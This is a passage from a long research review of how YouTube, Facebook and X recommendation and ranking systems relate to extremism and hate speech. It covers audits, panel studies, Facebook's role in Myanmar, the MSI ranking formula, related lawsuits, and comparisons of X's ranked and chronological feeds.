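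In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) objected that very few viewers comment. The most popular video by the psychologist Jordan Peterson had 4.7 million views and ten thousand comments. They added that some people comment to provoke. Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated this second objection by reading 900 random comments, only five of which criticised the video. The objection about numbers is harder to answer, since commenters are probably keener than other viewers and more likely to seek out more extreme material on their own.

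Ledwich and Zaitsev then labelled 816 political channels and recorded what YouTube recommended next to the channels' videos. They concluded that the algorithm actively discourages people from visiting extremist channels and favours mainstream media and cable news over independent creators. But they collected the recommendations as an anonymous visitor with no viewing history, arguing that YouTube was unlikely to use vastly different criteria for people who log in. McCann replied in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"* that results collected this way cover only people who are new to the site. Ledwich and Zaitsev's argument is weak, because Tufekci's charge was that the software learns a person's taste and then intensifies it, and it can't learn the taste of a visitor with no history.

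### What viewers did

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. This is the largest body of evidence on viewing before YouTube changed its recommendations. They labelled 974 political channels, with a separate "anti-woke" category for channels that mainly oppose progressive movements. People who mostly watched far-right news made up about 0.05% of users. This group did not grow over the four years, but far-right channels' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. In an average month, about 335,000 Americans watched at least one far-right video.

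The researchers used these records to test whether the recommender pulled people towards the far right. If it did, far-right videos should be more common late in a long session, after it has had many chances to suggest them. They were no more common late than early, and they were rarer in long sessions than in short ones. Most sessions (80%) consisted of a single video. The far-right audience was also about three times as likely as the average user to read far-right websites, which suggests that they were already interested in far-right content when they came to YouTube.

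The page that people visited just before a video gives a rough idea of how they found it:

| Page visited just before a far-right video | Share of views |
|---|---|
| A website outside YouTube | 41% |
| Another YouTube video | 36% |
| YouTube's homepage | 8% |
| A channel's own page | 7% |
| A search | 6% |

The paper stresses that people were about twice as likely to reach these videos from elsewhere as from another video. But YouTube also fills its homepage with recommendations, so the recommender could account for as much as 44% of these views, and for more if some videos played in background tabs. The true share is probably lower, because people also move from one video to another without following recommendations.

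Chen and colleagues could also see the recommendations that people ignored, because 1,181 Americans let a browser extension save the YouTube pages they viewed from July to December 2020. The saved pages showed whether the person already subscribed to the channel. The researchers used experts' lists of 290 extremist channels, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The second list is broad and includes Joe Rogan's podcast, which accounted for over a fifth of the time people spent on the alternative channels.

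Six percent of participants watched any extremist video, and 15% watched any alternative one. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. About 85% of views of extremist videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel, and roughly half followed a visit to a site outside YouTube. The heaviest viewers tended to be people who had expressed hostility to women in a survey two years earlier. The study's model predicts 0.08 minutes of extremist video a week for someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism and 51 minutes for someone with the highest.

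The team then counted rabbit holes, which they defined by several conditions. Each row of the table adds a condition to the ones above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was in a more extreme category than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
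| The person subscribed to no channel of that category | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| The channel was extremist, not merely alternative | 0.002% | 1.0% |

One visit in 50,000 is very rare, but following such a recommendation was less rare among participants, 1% of whom did so in about five months. If the same share of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users did so, that would be 2.5 million people, most of whom would presumably watch for a minute and leave.

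The definition may also exclude people whom recommendations had already won over. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would appear in the 2020 data as a committed fan who did not need recommendations to find it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019, and they treat their count as a lower bound.

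YouTube's recommendations depended heavily on what people were already watching. Recommendations for extremist channels were very rare next to mainstream videos, but 41% of the recommendations next to an extremist video led to another. A viewer who arrives at one from a link on Gab, a lightly moderated social network, therefore finds plenty more to watch, much as O'Callaghan and colleagues had described.

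### Accounts trained to be partisan

Anonymous visitors are a poor test of personalisation, so later audits used accounts with a history of activity. In *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, Whittaker and colleagues (2021) compared three platforms in what they describe as the first experiment on the subject to account for personalisation. After an account had engaged with far-right material, YouTube promoted extreme and fringe content to it, while Reddit and Gab did not. This result does not show that Gab is safer, because a site can be full of extremist posts without its recommender increasing the share that users see.

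The largest audit is *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023). They set up 100,000 sock puppets, each of which watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece. They then recorded each puppet's homepage and had the puppet follow the top "up next" suggestion 20 times.

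They judged a video's slant from the people who shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known conservative accounts (R) and liberal accounts (L) these people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers followed 90 conservative and 10 liberal accounts scores 0.8. The puppets' homepages matched their training. The first recommendation was strongly right-wing for 65.5% of the most right-wing puppets and strongly left-wing for 58% of the most left-wing ones. As the puppets followed the recommendations, the average slant of like-minded videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. The change on the right is tiny, equivalent to the conservative share of accounts followed rising from 88.5% to 89.5%. The score also describes a video's audience, not its content, as in the 2015 Facebook study.

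An earlier draft of the same study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), concluded more boldly that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". In that draft, the right-wing average rose from 0.78 to 0.83. The published version calls the increases in extremity "substantively small".

The published paper does report one worrying trend. The share of recommendations from channels the researchers listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell. About 36% of puppets encountered at least one such channel. That figure follows from the small percentages, because at a steady rate of 2%, a run of 20 recommendations will include at least one problematic channel about a third of the time. The list covers religious conservatives and socialists as well as white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory.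 Ledwich and Zaitsev, who supplied some of these categories, give the mainstream conservative commentator Ben Shapiro as an example of a religious conservative.

The audits disagree about which political side the software favours. Haroon and colleagues found that it leaned right. Even puppets trained on an even mix of strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing videos got mostly right-leaning homepages, though there were only about thirty such puppets. Megan Brown and colleagues at New York University asked real people to log in to their own accounts and click on recommendations by a fixed rule, and found that recommendations leaned to the centre-right for everyone. Ledwich and Zaitsev, using anonymous visits, had found that YouTube favoured left-leaning and neutral channels. Brown told the technology site The Markup, in an interview with Angwin, that her team counted a rabbit hole only when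 recommendations reached the most extreme 5% of the ideological range at either end. By that standard, rabbit holes were less common than people thought.

### Separating the recommender from the user

A biased recommendation does not prove that the recommender makes viewing more biased, because the user might have chosen something more partisan without it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) presents a method to test whether the recommender has this effect.

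1. The researchers take a real person's record of 120 YouTube videos, in order, from a panel of desktop users.
2. Four automated accounts log in and watch the first 60 videos, with watch times and pauses modelled on the person's own. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. One account, the control, goes on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos.
4. The other three stop imitating the person and follow a rule for 60 videos. One always takes the top "up next" suggestion, another picks at random from the sidebar, and another picks at random from the homepage.
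5. The researchers score every video for partisanship and subtract:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person's last 60 videos average 0.20 and those of the "up next" account average 0.08. Someone running an ordinary audit would have only the 0.08, which is to the right of neutral, and would report a biased recommender. The difference between the two averages is 0.12, so this person watched more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied. If the "up next" account had averaged 0.25, the difference would be −0.05, and the recommender would be moving the viewer toward more partisan videos.

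The test used 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. On average, all three rule-following accounts ended up with less partisan videos than the real people. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. Ten more such videos widened it by 0.02 to 0.03, roughly a third of the standard deviation of partisanship across videos. The accounts also did not drift towards the extremes over the 60 steps. A further test with left-wing viewers gave similar results.

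A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer stops watching far-right videos. Accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, however long the earlier history. On the homepage, a few remained even after 90, and they faded more slowly when the far-right history was longer. Someone trying to stop watching far-right videos would therefore still see some recommended when they open YouTube.

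This is the best evidence that following YouTube's suggestions does not radicalise people, but what it measures as "preference" can include the recommender's influence. The control account repeats what a real person watched, and that person found some of the videos through recommendations. If YouTube shows 20 suggestions, two of them far-right, and the person always picks those two, the subtraction counts the result entirely as preference, although the recommender suggested the videos. The experiment compares people's choices with blindly following recommendations, so it cannot show what people would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations.

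The method has other limits. The accounts went through months of viewing in two or three days, the scores apply to whole channels, and only 17 of the histories came from the heaviest far-right viewers. The researchers ran the experiments in early 2023 and say that their findings apply only to YouTube after the 2019 change.

### Whether slanted recommendations change minds

None of these studies measured whether recommendations change people's opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants, using a copy of YouTube they built.

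In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then picked the next from four suggestions, up to five videos in all. For a random half of participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other half got two from each side. The researchers took the suggestions from YouTube's recommendations for those videos, removing some to get the mix they wanted. Participants stayed for 23 minutes on average.

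The slanted suggestions raised the share of liberal videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives watched by 12. Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most differences were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in one of the two minimum-wage experiments. A shift of 0.04 would mean that 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. They also found that the opening video affected moderates' opinions, so the method could detect at least some persuasion.

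In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a series about the minimum wage that grew steadily more extreme, and others watched one that stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme series made no detectable difference. The researchers had built it artificially because YouTube's actual recommendations tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

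These results make it unlikely that a typical person's views shift quickly when YouTube's recommendations favor one side. They are less informative about extremism. The two versions differed in only one suggestion out of four, the session lasted less than half an hour, and the topic was the minimum wage, which does not drive people to terrorism. The team avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, so the experiment did not test the kind of video that caused the alarm.

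### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because averages can hide rare cases. If recommendations strongly radicalised one person in 1,000, moving them half the length of Liu and colleagues' scale, the average shift would be 0.0005 of the scale's length, about a fortieth of the smallest effect that the experiments could reliably detect. Yet one in 1,000 of YouTube's American users is 250,000 people. No study of averages can rule this out, and Liu and colleagues make the same point about small, vulnerable groups.

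On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. He told New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry, which reported in 2020, that YouTube had been a far more significant source of information and inspiration for him than far-right websites. The commission found this consistent with the other evidence, although he had also used the message boards 4chan and 8chan. It did not choose between the theory that recommendations drove viewers to ever more extreme videos and the rival theory that YouTube made it rewarding to produce far-right videos for people who already wanted them. The case does not settle whether he found the videos through recommendations, searches or links. American lawsuits over recommended terrorist videos have raised a similar question.

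The rival theory deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a platform that hosts and pays extremist creators can help them even if its recommender is harmless. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) takes this approach, treating extremism as a product of what creators supply and what viewers demand, both of which respond to the platform's incentives.

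Studies also differ in the years they cover. Tufekci wrote before the 2019 change, but nearly all the recommendations researchers have since analysed date from after it. Nobody outside the company can rebuild the old system to test it. Browsing records from 2016 to 2019 are evidence against a strong effect in those years, but they don't show what YouTube recommended. The critics may therefore have been right at the time, and YouTube may then have fixed much of the problem, perhaps in response to their criticism.

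Sock puppets accept every suggestion, while people mostly ignore fringe ones unless they already like that kind of video. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* concluded in 2022 that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". The audits support this conclusion, which is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that few people take those pathways.

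Researchers also define extremism differently. Ribeiro and colleagues put the commentator Stefan Molyneux in the alt-lite, so they count a viewer who moves from him to an alt-right channel as becoming more extreme. Chen and colleagues already class him as extremist, so they might not count the same move as a change.

### Shorts

The studies of real viewers either predate Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, or recorded viewing only on desktop computers. On Shorts, as on TikTok, the next video starts when the viewer swipes, so people choose less of what they watch, and choosing seems to have protected them elsewhere on the site.

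Early audits of Shorts mostly examine changes of subject. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) collected 50 successive recommendations after each of 2,137 general-interest videos under three settings, or 320,550 in all. It measured whether the feed stayed on the original topic, whether it turned from politics to entertainment and how its emotional tone changed. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), which compares still images taken from successive videos, cites studies of short-video feeds that found a rapid drift from controversial starting videos to apolitical ones, the reverse of a rabbit hole. That drift is the feed's default behaviour, though, and a teenager who lingers on every far-right clip would give the software quite different data.

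## Facebook in Myanmar and the spread of hate speech

Hateful content can harm people who never see it, and the gravest case is Myanmar. Critics accuse Facebook of contributing to the army's mass killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, in 2017. There is strong evidence that the army and its supporters used Facebook to spread hatred, and the company has admitted that it did too little to stop them. It is far harder to say how much Facebook's ranking contributed, because nobody has published a measurement.

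### The violence and Facebook's place in Myanmar

Myanmar's government had denied most Rohingya citizenship for decades. In October 2016 Rohingya militants attacked police posts in the western state of Rakhine, and the army responded with raids that drove tens of thousands of villagers into Bangladesh. The militants attacked again on 25 August 2017. Over the following weeks soldiers, police and some local civilians burned hundreds of villages, raped women and killed thousands of people. United Nations investigators considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. The operation forced more than 700,000 people across the border, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar’s Rohingya*.

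Facebook was still new to most people in Myanmar. Mobile phones had been a luxury until foreign operators entered the market in 2014 and prices collapsed. Many of the new phones came with Facebook already installed. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used it, according to an estimate in Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). For most users, Facebook was the internet. In Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman says that people in Myanmar saw Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network. Users therefore saw few other sources that could contradict a false story in their feed.

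### What the inquiries concluded

The best-known verdict on Facebook's role came in March 2018, when Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN's fact-finding mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, and that social media there meant Facebook (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). In its written report that August, the mission was more cautious. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate (Opinio Juris, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, 2018). It also called Facebook's response slow and ineffective. The mission asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to real violence, so it evidently did not think it had settled that question.

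The mission blamed Myanmar's military leaders more than Facebook. Euronews (2018) reported that the mission named the army's commander-in-chief and five other generals as the chief suspects, and concluded that the civilian government had "contributed to the commission of atrocity crimes", in part by letting hate speech thrive. Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reprints the mission's advice to social media companies, which includes basing their content moderation on international human rights law.

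Facebook paid BSR, a consultancy on corporate responsibility, to write the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), but BSR kept editorial control. Facebook's statement, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), summarised BSR's main finding, that before 2018 the company was not doing enough to keep people from using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence", and Facebook agreed with it. BSR emphasised a minority of users who set out to incite violence and a population still learning to judge what it read online. A critic in Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment anodyne and objected that news outlets had taken it for a confession.

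Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) goes much further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses they suffered and owes them a remedy. It is the only one of these inquiries to focus on ranking, and the only one published after Facebook's internal documents leaked in 2021.

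### Propaganda, moderation and ranking

The inquiries differ partly because they stress different causes: what people posted, what moderators failed to remove and what the ranking then did with the rest. These causes multiply one another:

views of hateful posts = posts written × share that moderators miss × average views per remaining post

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write 1,000 hateful posts, moderators miss 90% of them and each remaining post gets 500 views, for a total of 450,000. If moderators had missed only half, the total would have been 250,000. If they had missed 90% but a different ranking had halved the views per post, it would have been 225,000. An army propaganda campaign and Facebook's ranking could therefore both have contributed to the spread of hate speech, and proof of one's role would not rule out the other's.

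The evidence is strongest for propaganda. In October 2018 the *New York Times*, as summarised by TRANSCEND, reported that the military had used Facebook for years to spread hate propaganda and false news. According to the newspaper, as many as 700 people worked on the operation, building audiences through pages that posed as fan pages for pop stars and other celebrities. When Facebook removed a first batch of military-linked pages and accounts in August 2018, almost 12 million people were following them. A chronological feed would have shown those followers the same posts. Military intelligence also sent messages that involved no feed ranking. In September 2017 it used Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service, to warn Buddhists of coming Muslim attacks and Muslims of coming Buddhist protests.

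Hatred of the Rohingya was widespread before Facebook was. In 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online, Buddhist mobs and security forces in Rakhine State drove more than 100,000 people, most of them Rohingya, from their homes. Such violence could therefore happen without Facebook, but the violence of 2017 might have been less severe without it.

Good evidence, much of it from Facebook, also shows that moderation failed. Steve Stecklow reported for Reuters in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. In the last quarter of 2017, just after the worst of the violence, Facebook found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before a user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018 that figure was 63%, and the company acted on about 64,000 pieces of content. Facebook (2018) published these numbers in its response to BSR. So in 2017 the system depended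 on users to report hateful posts, and Rohingya refugees who later sued Meta allege that the reporting tool was only in English.

Hate speech on social media remains a problem in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports 612 posts with hate speech serious enough to call for action, found during a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. This count doesn't show how common such posts are.

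The evidence on ranking is weaker. Amnesty quotes an internal document from August 2019 in which a Facebook employee wrote that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on the platform. The employee had access to data that outsiders lack, but was describing Facebook in general, two years after the expulsions.

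In 2014, activists in Myanmar ran a campaign against hate speech, and Facebook supported it with digital stickers that users could post under hateful content to object to it. According to Amnesty International, the software treated the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying the posts and showed the posts to more people. This episode, which took place before 2017, illustrates how engagement-based ranking could spread hate speech in Myanmar, but it is an anecdote without numbers. Only Facebook had the data to compare the reach of anti-Rohingya posts with the reach they would have had in a chronological feed. Researchers later made a similar comparison for hostile posts on X.

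### The 2018 ranking change

Many accounts of Facebook and hatred centre on the "meaningful social interactions" formula, or MSI, which the company announced in January 2018. Users had been commenting and posting less, and the company wanted to reverse the decline. Internal documents give the points for each kind of interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
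| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook generally counted a comment as significant if it was at least about five words long. The point values come from Metz. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report on the same formula by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), gives the same values except that it lists five points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people were, using 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

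Suppose Facebook expects two posts to draw the reactions below. The numbers are again invented.

| | A friend's photo of a new school | A stranger's rumour that a Muslim shopkeeper insulted a monk |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 10 "love" | 40 "angry" |
| Long comments | 2 | 15 |
| Reshares with text | 0 | 5 |
| All interactions | 112 | 80 |
| Points | 100 + 50 + 60 = 210 | 20 + 200 + 450 + 150 = 820 |

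The school photo draws more interactions, but the rumour gets nearly four times as many points. Even if the stranger's rumour has its total multiplied by 0.3 and the friend's photo keeps its full 210 points, the rumour still ranks higher, with 246. Some of the 15 long comments may say that the rumour is false, but each of those earns it 30 points too. The result depends on the exact numbers, though. Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, which would leave the rumour with 620 × 0.3 = 186 points, below the photo.

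Facebook set the formula's weights in little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and combined the answers with experiments on how feedback affects how much people post. The respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, pointed out to CNN that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The formula could therefore count an argument as meaningful. Facebook also assumed that its platform was a place for friends, which doesn't fit well with Zuckerman's description of Myanmar. An employee noted in 2019 that people there took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, yet at the time the formula gave it as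 much weight as any other reaction.

Documents disclosed in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, show that staff had warned about the change within a year. According to a November 2018 memo on links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers, posts with more negative comments got more clicks. Other researchers at the company found that both misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties also complained. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

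Parties have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own nastiness, so the Polish estimate is weak evidence that Facebook caused it. But the feed experiments of 2020 could not have detected the effect it describes, because nastier posts by parties would also reach the control group.

Facebook staff proposed weakening one part of the ranking formula, "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which raised a post if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, doing this for posts on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to Hagey and Horwitz, changes were already under way in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. When staff asked to go further, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the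 change if it seriously reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook's treatment of Myanmar as a special case suggests that its staff thought ranking could be dangerous there, at least by 2020.

Facebook replied that every algorithm risks promoting some objectionable content and that it had a team working on the problem. A spokeswoman told CNN the company had tested several versions before the launch. She said the new formula was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares.

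The new formula, with its 30-point comment, came too late to explain the violence and expulsions of 2017. Facebook built it that December, when most of the refugees had already fled, and launched it early in 2018. But if the change was modest, as the spokeswoman said, the earlier ranking rewarded much the same behaviour. Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, wrote in his announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, that Facebook already used the number of reactions, comments and shares to decide how high a post appeared. Merrill and Oremus reported that the fivefold weight for emoji reactions also dates from 2017. The older engagement-based ranking therefore remains a possible cause, though its weights are mostly unknown.

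### Evidence from Germany

The best evidence that social media can turn hatred into violence comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees between 2015 and early 2017. They measured online hostility by the weekly number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. They estimated Facebook use in each municipality by counting local followers of Nutella's German page, on the reasonable assumption that liking a chocolate spread has little to do with politics.

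In weeks with more posts about refugees, attacks rose more in municipalities with heavy Facebook use than in otherwise similar ones with light use. This pattern alone doesn't show that the posts led to attacks, because a crime by a refugee might prompt both, and towns with many Facebook users might react more strongly to such news for some other reason. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at internet and Facebook outages, which have nothing to do with refugees. During outages, the extra attacks in places with heavy use largely disappeared. If the news itself had caused the extra attacks, the outages should have made little difference.

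The German study is good evidence about Facebook as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of ranking, because an outage cuts off the feed, groups and private messages at once and would do so even if the feed were chronological. The result also applies imperfectly to Myanmar, where an army acting on its generals' orders did most of the killing. It is more relevant to the civilians who joined in. Online hatred may also have made the army's campaign easier for the public to accept, but the study did not test that.

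### The lawsuits over Myanmar and Ethiopia

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in 2021 for at least $150 billion. The first plaintiff had fled Myanmar after the military detained her father in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*, so her complaint targets the ranking system Facebook introduced in 2009, not the 2018 formula. It alleges that the system promoted toxic posts because people interacted with them, and that likes and comments then encouraged users to write more.

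A district court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had sued too late. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars claims treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Under the court's precedents, recommending users' posts counts as publishing them. The judges also held that Facebook had not helped to create the hateful content, because the complaint did not plausibly allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts. Courts assume at this stage that plausible allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether ranking contributed to the violence.

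The plaintiffs' complaint about the English-only reporting tool might have had a better chance. The Ninth Circuit noted that in 2025 it had let a claim about reporting tools proceed against Twitter, but it found that the Rohingya plaintiffs had forfeited the argument by leaving it out of their reply brief.

All three judges thought their court had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, argued that a recommendation is the company's own message and urged a larger panel to reconsider the precedents. The law professor Eric Goldman disagreed, saying the facts looked like a straightforward case for Section 230, and complained that the panel had gone out of its way to question a law the lower court had not mentioned (Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*). The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing, which Meta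 opposed in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

A lawsuit in Kenya concerns the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which began in November 2020, when the 2018 formula was in use. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. Some commenters urged others to act quickly. Three weeks later men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son Abrham Meareg sued in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty legal adviser who had faced similar false accusations, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. The plaintiffs want a fund for victims, which Fortune (2022) put at about $2 billion and allAfrica's *Kenya* at $2.4 billion.

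They allege that Facebook's recommendations amplified violent posts. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), an opinion piece critical of Meta, adds that the company preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals would have hurt its meaningful social interactions (MSI) figures. If that is right, the MSI target behind the ranking also weakened moderation, and the two failures are hard to separate.

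Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company that was not registered in the country. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2025 (*Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence*, The Star, 2025), reasoning that Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed their case. The court scheduled a hearing on Meta's objections to new evidence from the plaintiffs for 12 November 2026, nearly four years after the filing.

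## X and the spread of hostile and political posts

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, lets users switch between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). This has allowed outside researchers to compare the two several times, a comparison that is missing for Myanmar. The results mostly agree. X's ranking has shown people angrier and more hostile posts than they would have seen in a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, and it has tended to favour the political right. In one large experiment, it also shifted people's opinions on current issues. The evidence on hateful content in the strict sense is much weaker, and all of these studies examined older versions of the ranking.

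### Findings from before the takeover

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random group of nearly two million accounts on the chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, a team of Twitter staff and academics, used this group as their baseline in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022). In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking increased the mainstream right's reach more than the mainstream left's. According to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), ranking also favoured right-leaning news sources, but the team found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

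Because Twitter assigned the accounts at random, ranking almost certainly caused the difference, but the experiment could not show why. Perhaps right-wing politicians' posts drew more reactions, and an engagement-based algorithm would rank such posts higher whoever wrote them.

Hostility to political opponents draws reactions. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021). The odds that people would share a post rose by 67% with each additional word about the opposing side. On Facebook, such words also went with "angry" reactions, which suggests that people respond to posts about opponents because the posts make them angry.

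This is only a correlation between wording and engagement. Hostile posts might get more shares because people choose to follow hostile accounts, in which case the posts would be shared just as much in a chronological feed. To find out what ranking adds, researchers have to compare a ranked feed with a chronological one for the same person.

### Anger in the ranked feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023, four months after Elon Musk bought the company. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the posts in random order and rated the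 author's emotions and politics, how each post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means more in the ranked feed.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
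| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The effect for anger is close to what researchers conventionally call medium, and it was much larger (0.75) among political posts alone. Sadness and anxiety rose too, but the happiness readers felt also rose, by 0.12, so the ranked feed was more emotional in general, not just more unpleasant. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis of the posts' content with labels from GPT-4, a language model.

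Both feeds belong to the same person at the same time, so differences between users cannot explain these results. The comparison may understate the effect of ranking, because people often follow accounts that the ranking showed them earlier, and those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, though the main political results held for left- and right-leaning users separately. The shift in how readers saw the other side is easier to over-interpret, because it records their reaction to a post they had just read, and that reaction may fade within hours.

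### The weight of a reply

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests why the ranking picks posts that people dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and collected both of their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed reflected their values, but the posts that the ranking was more likely to amplify tended to clash with those values.

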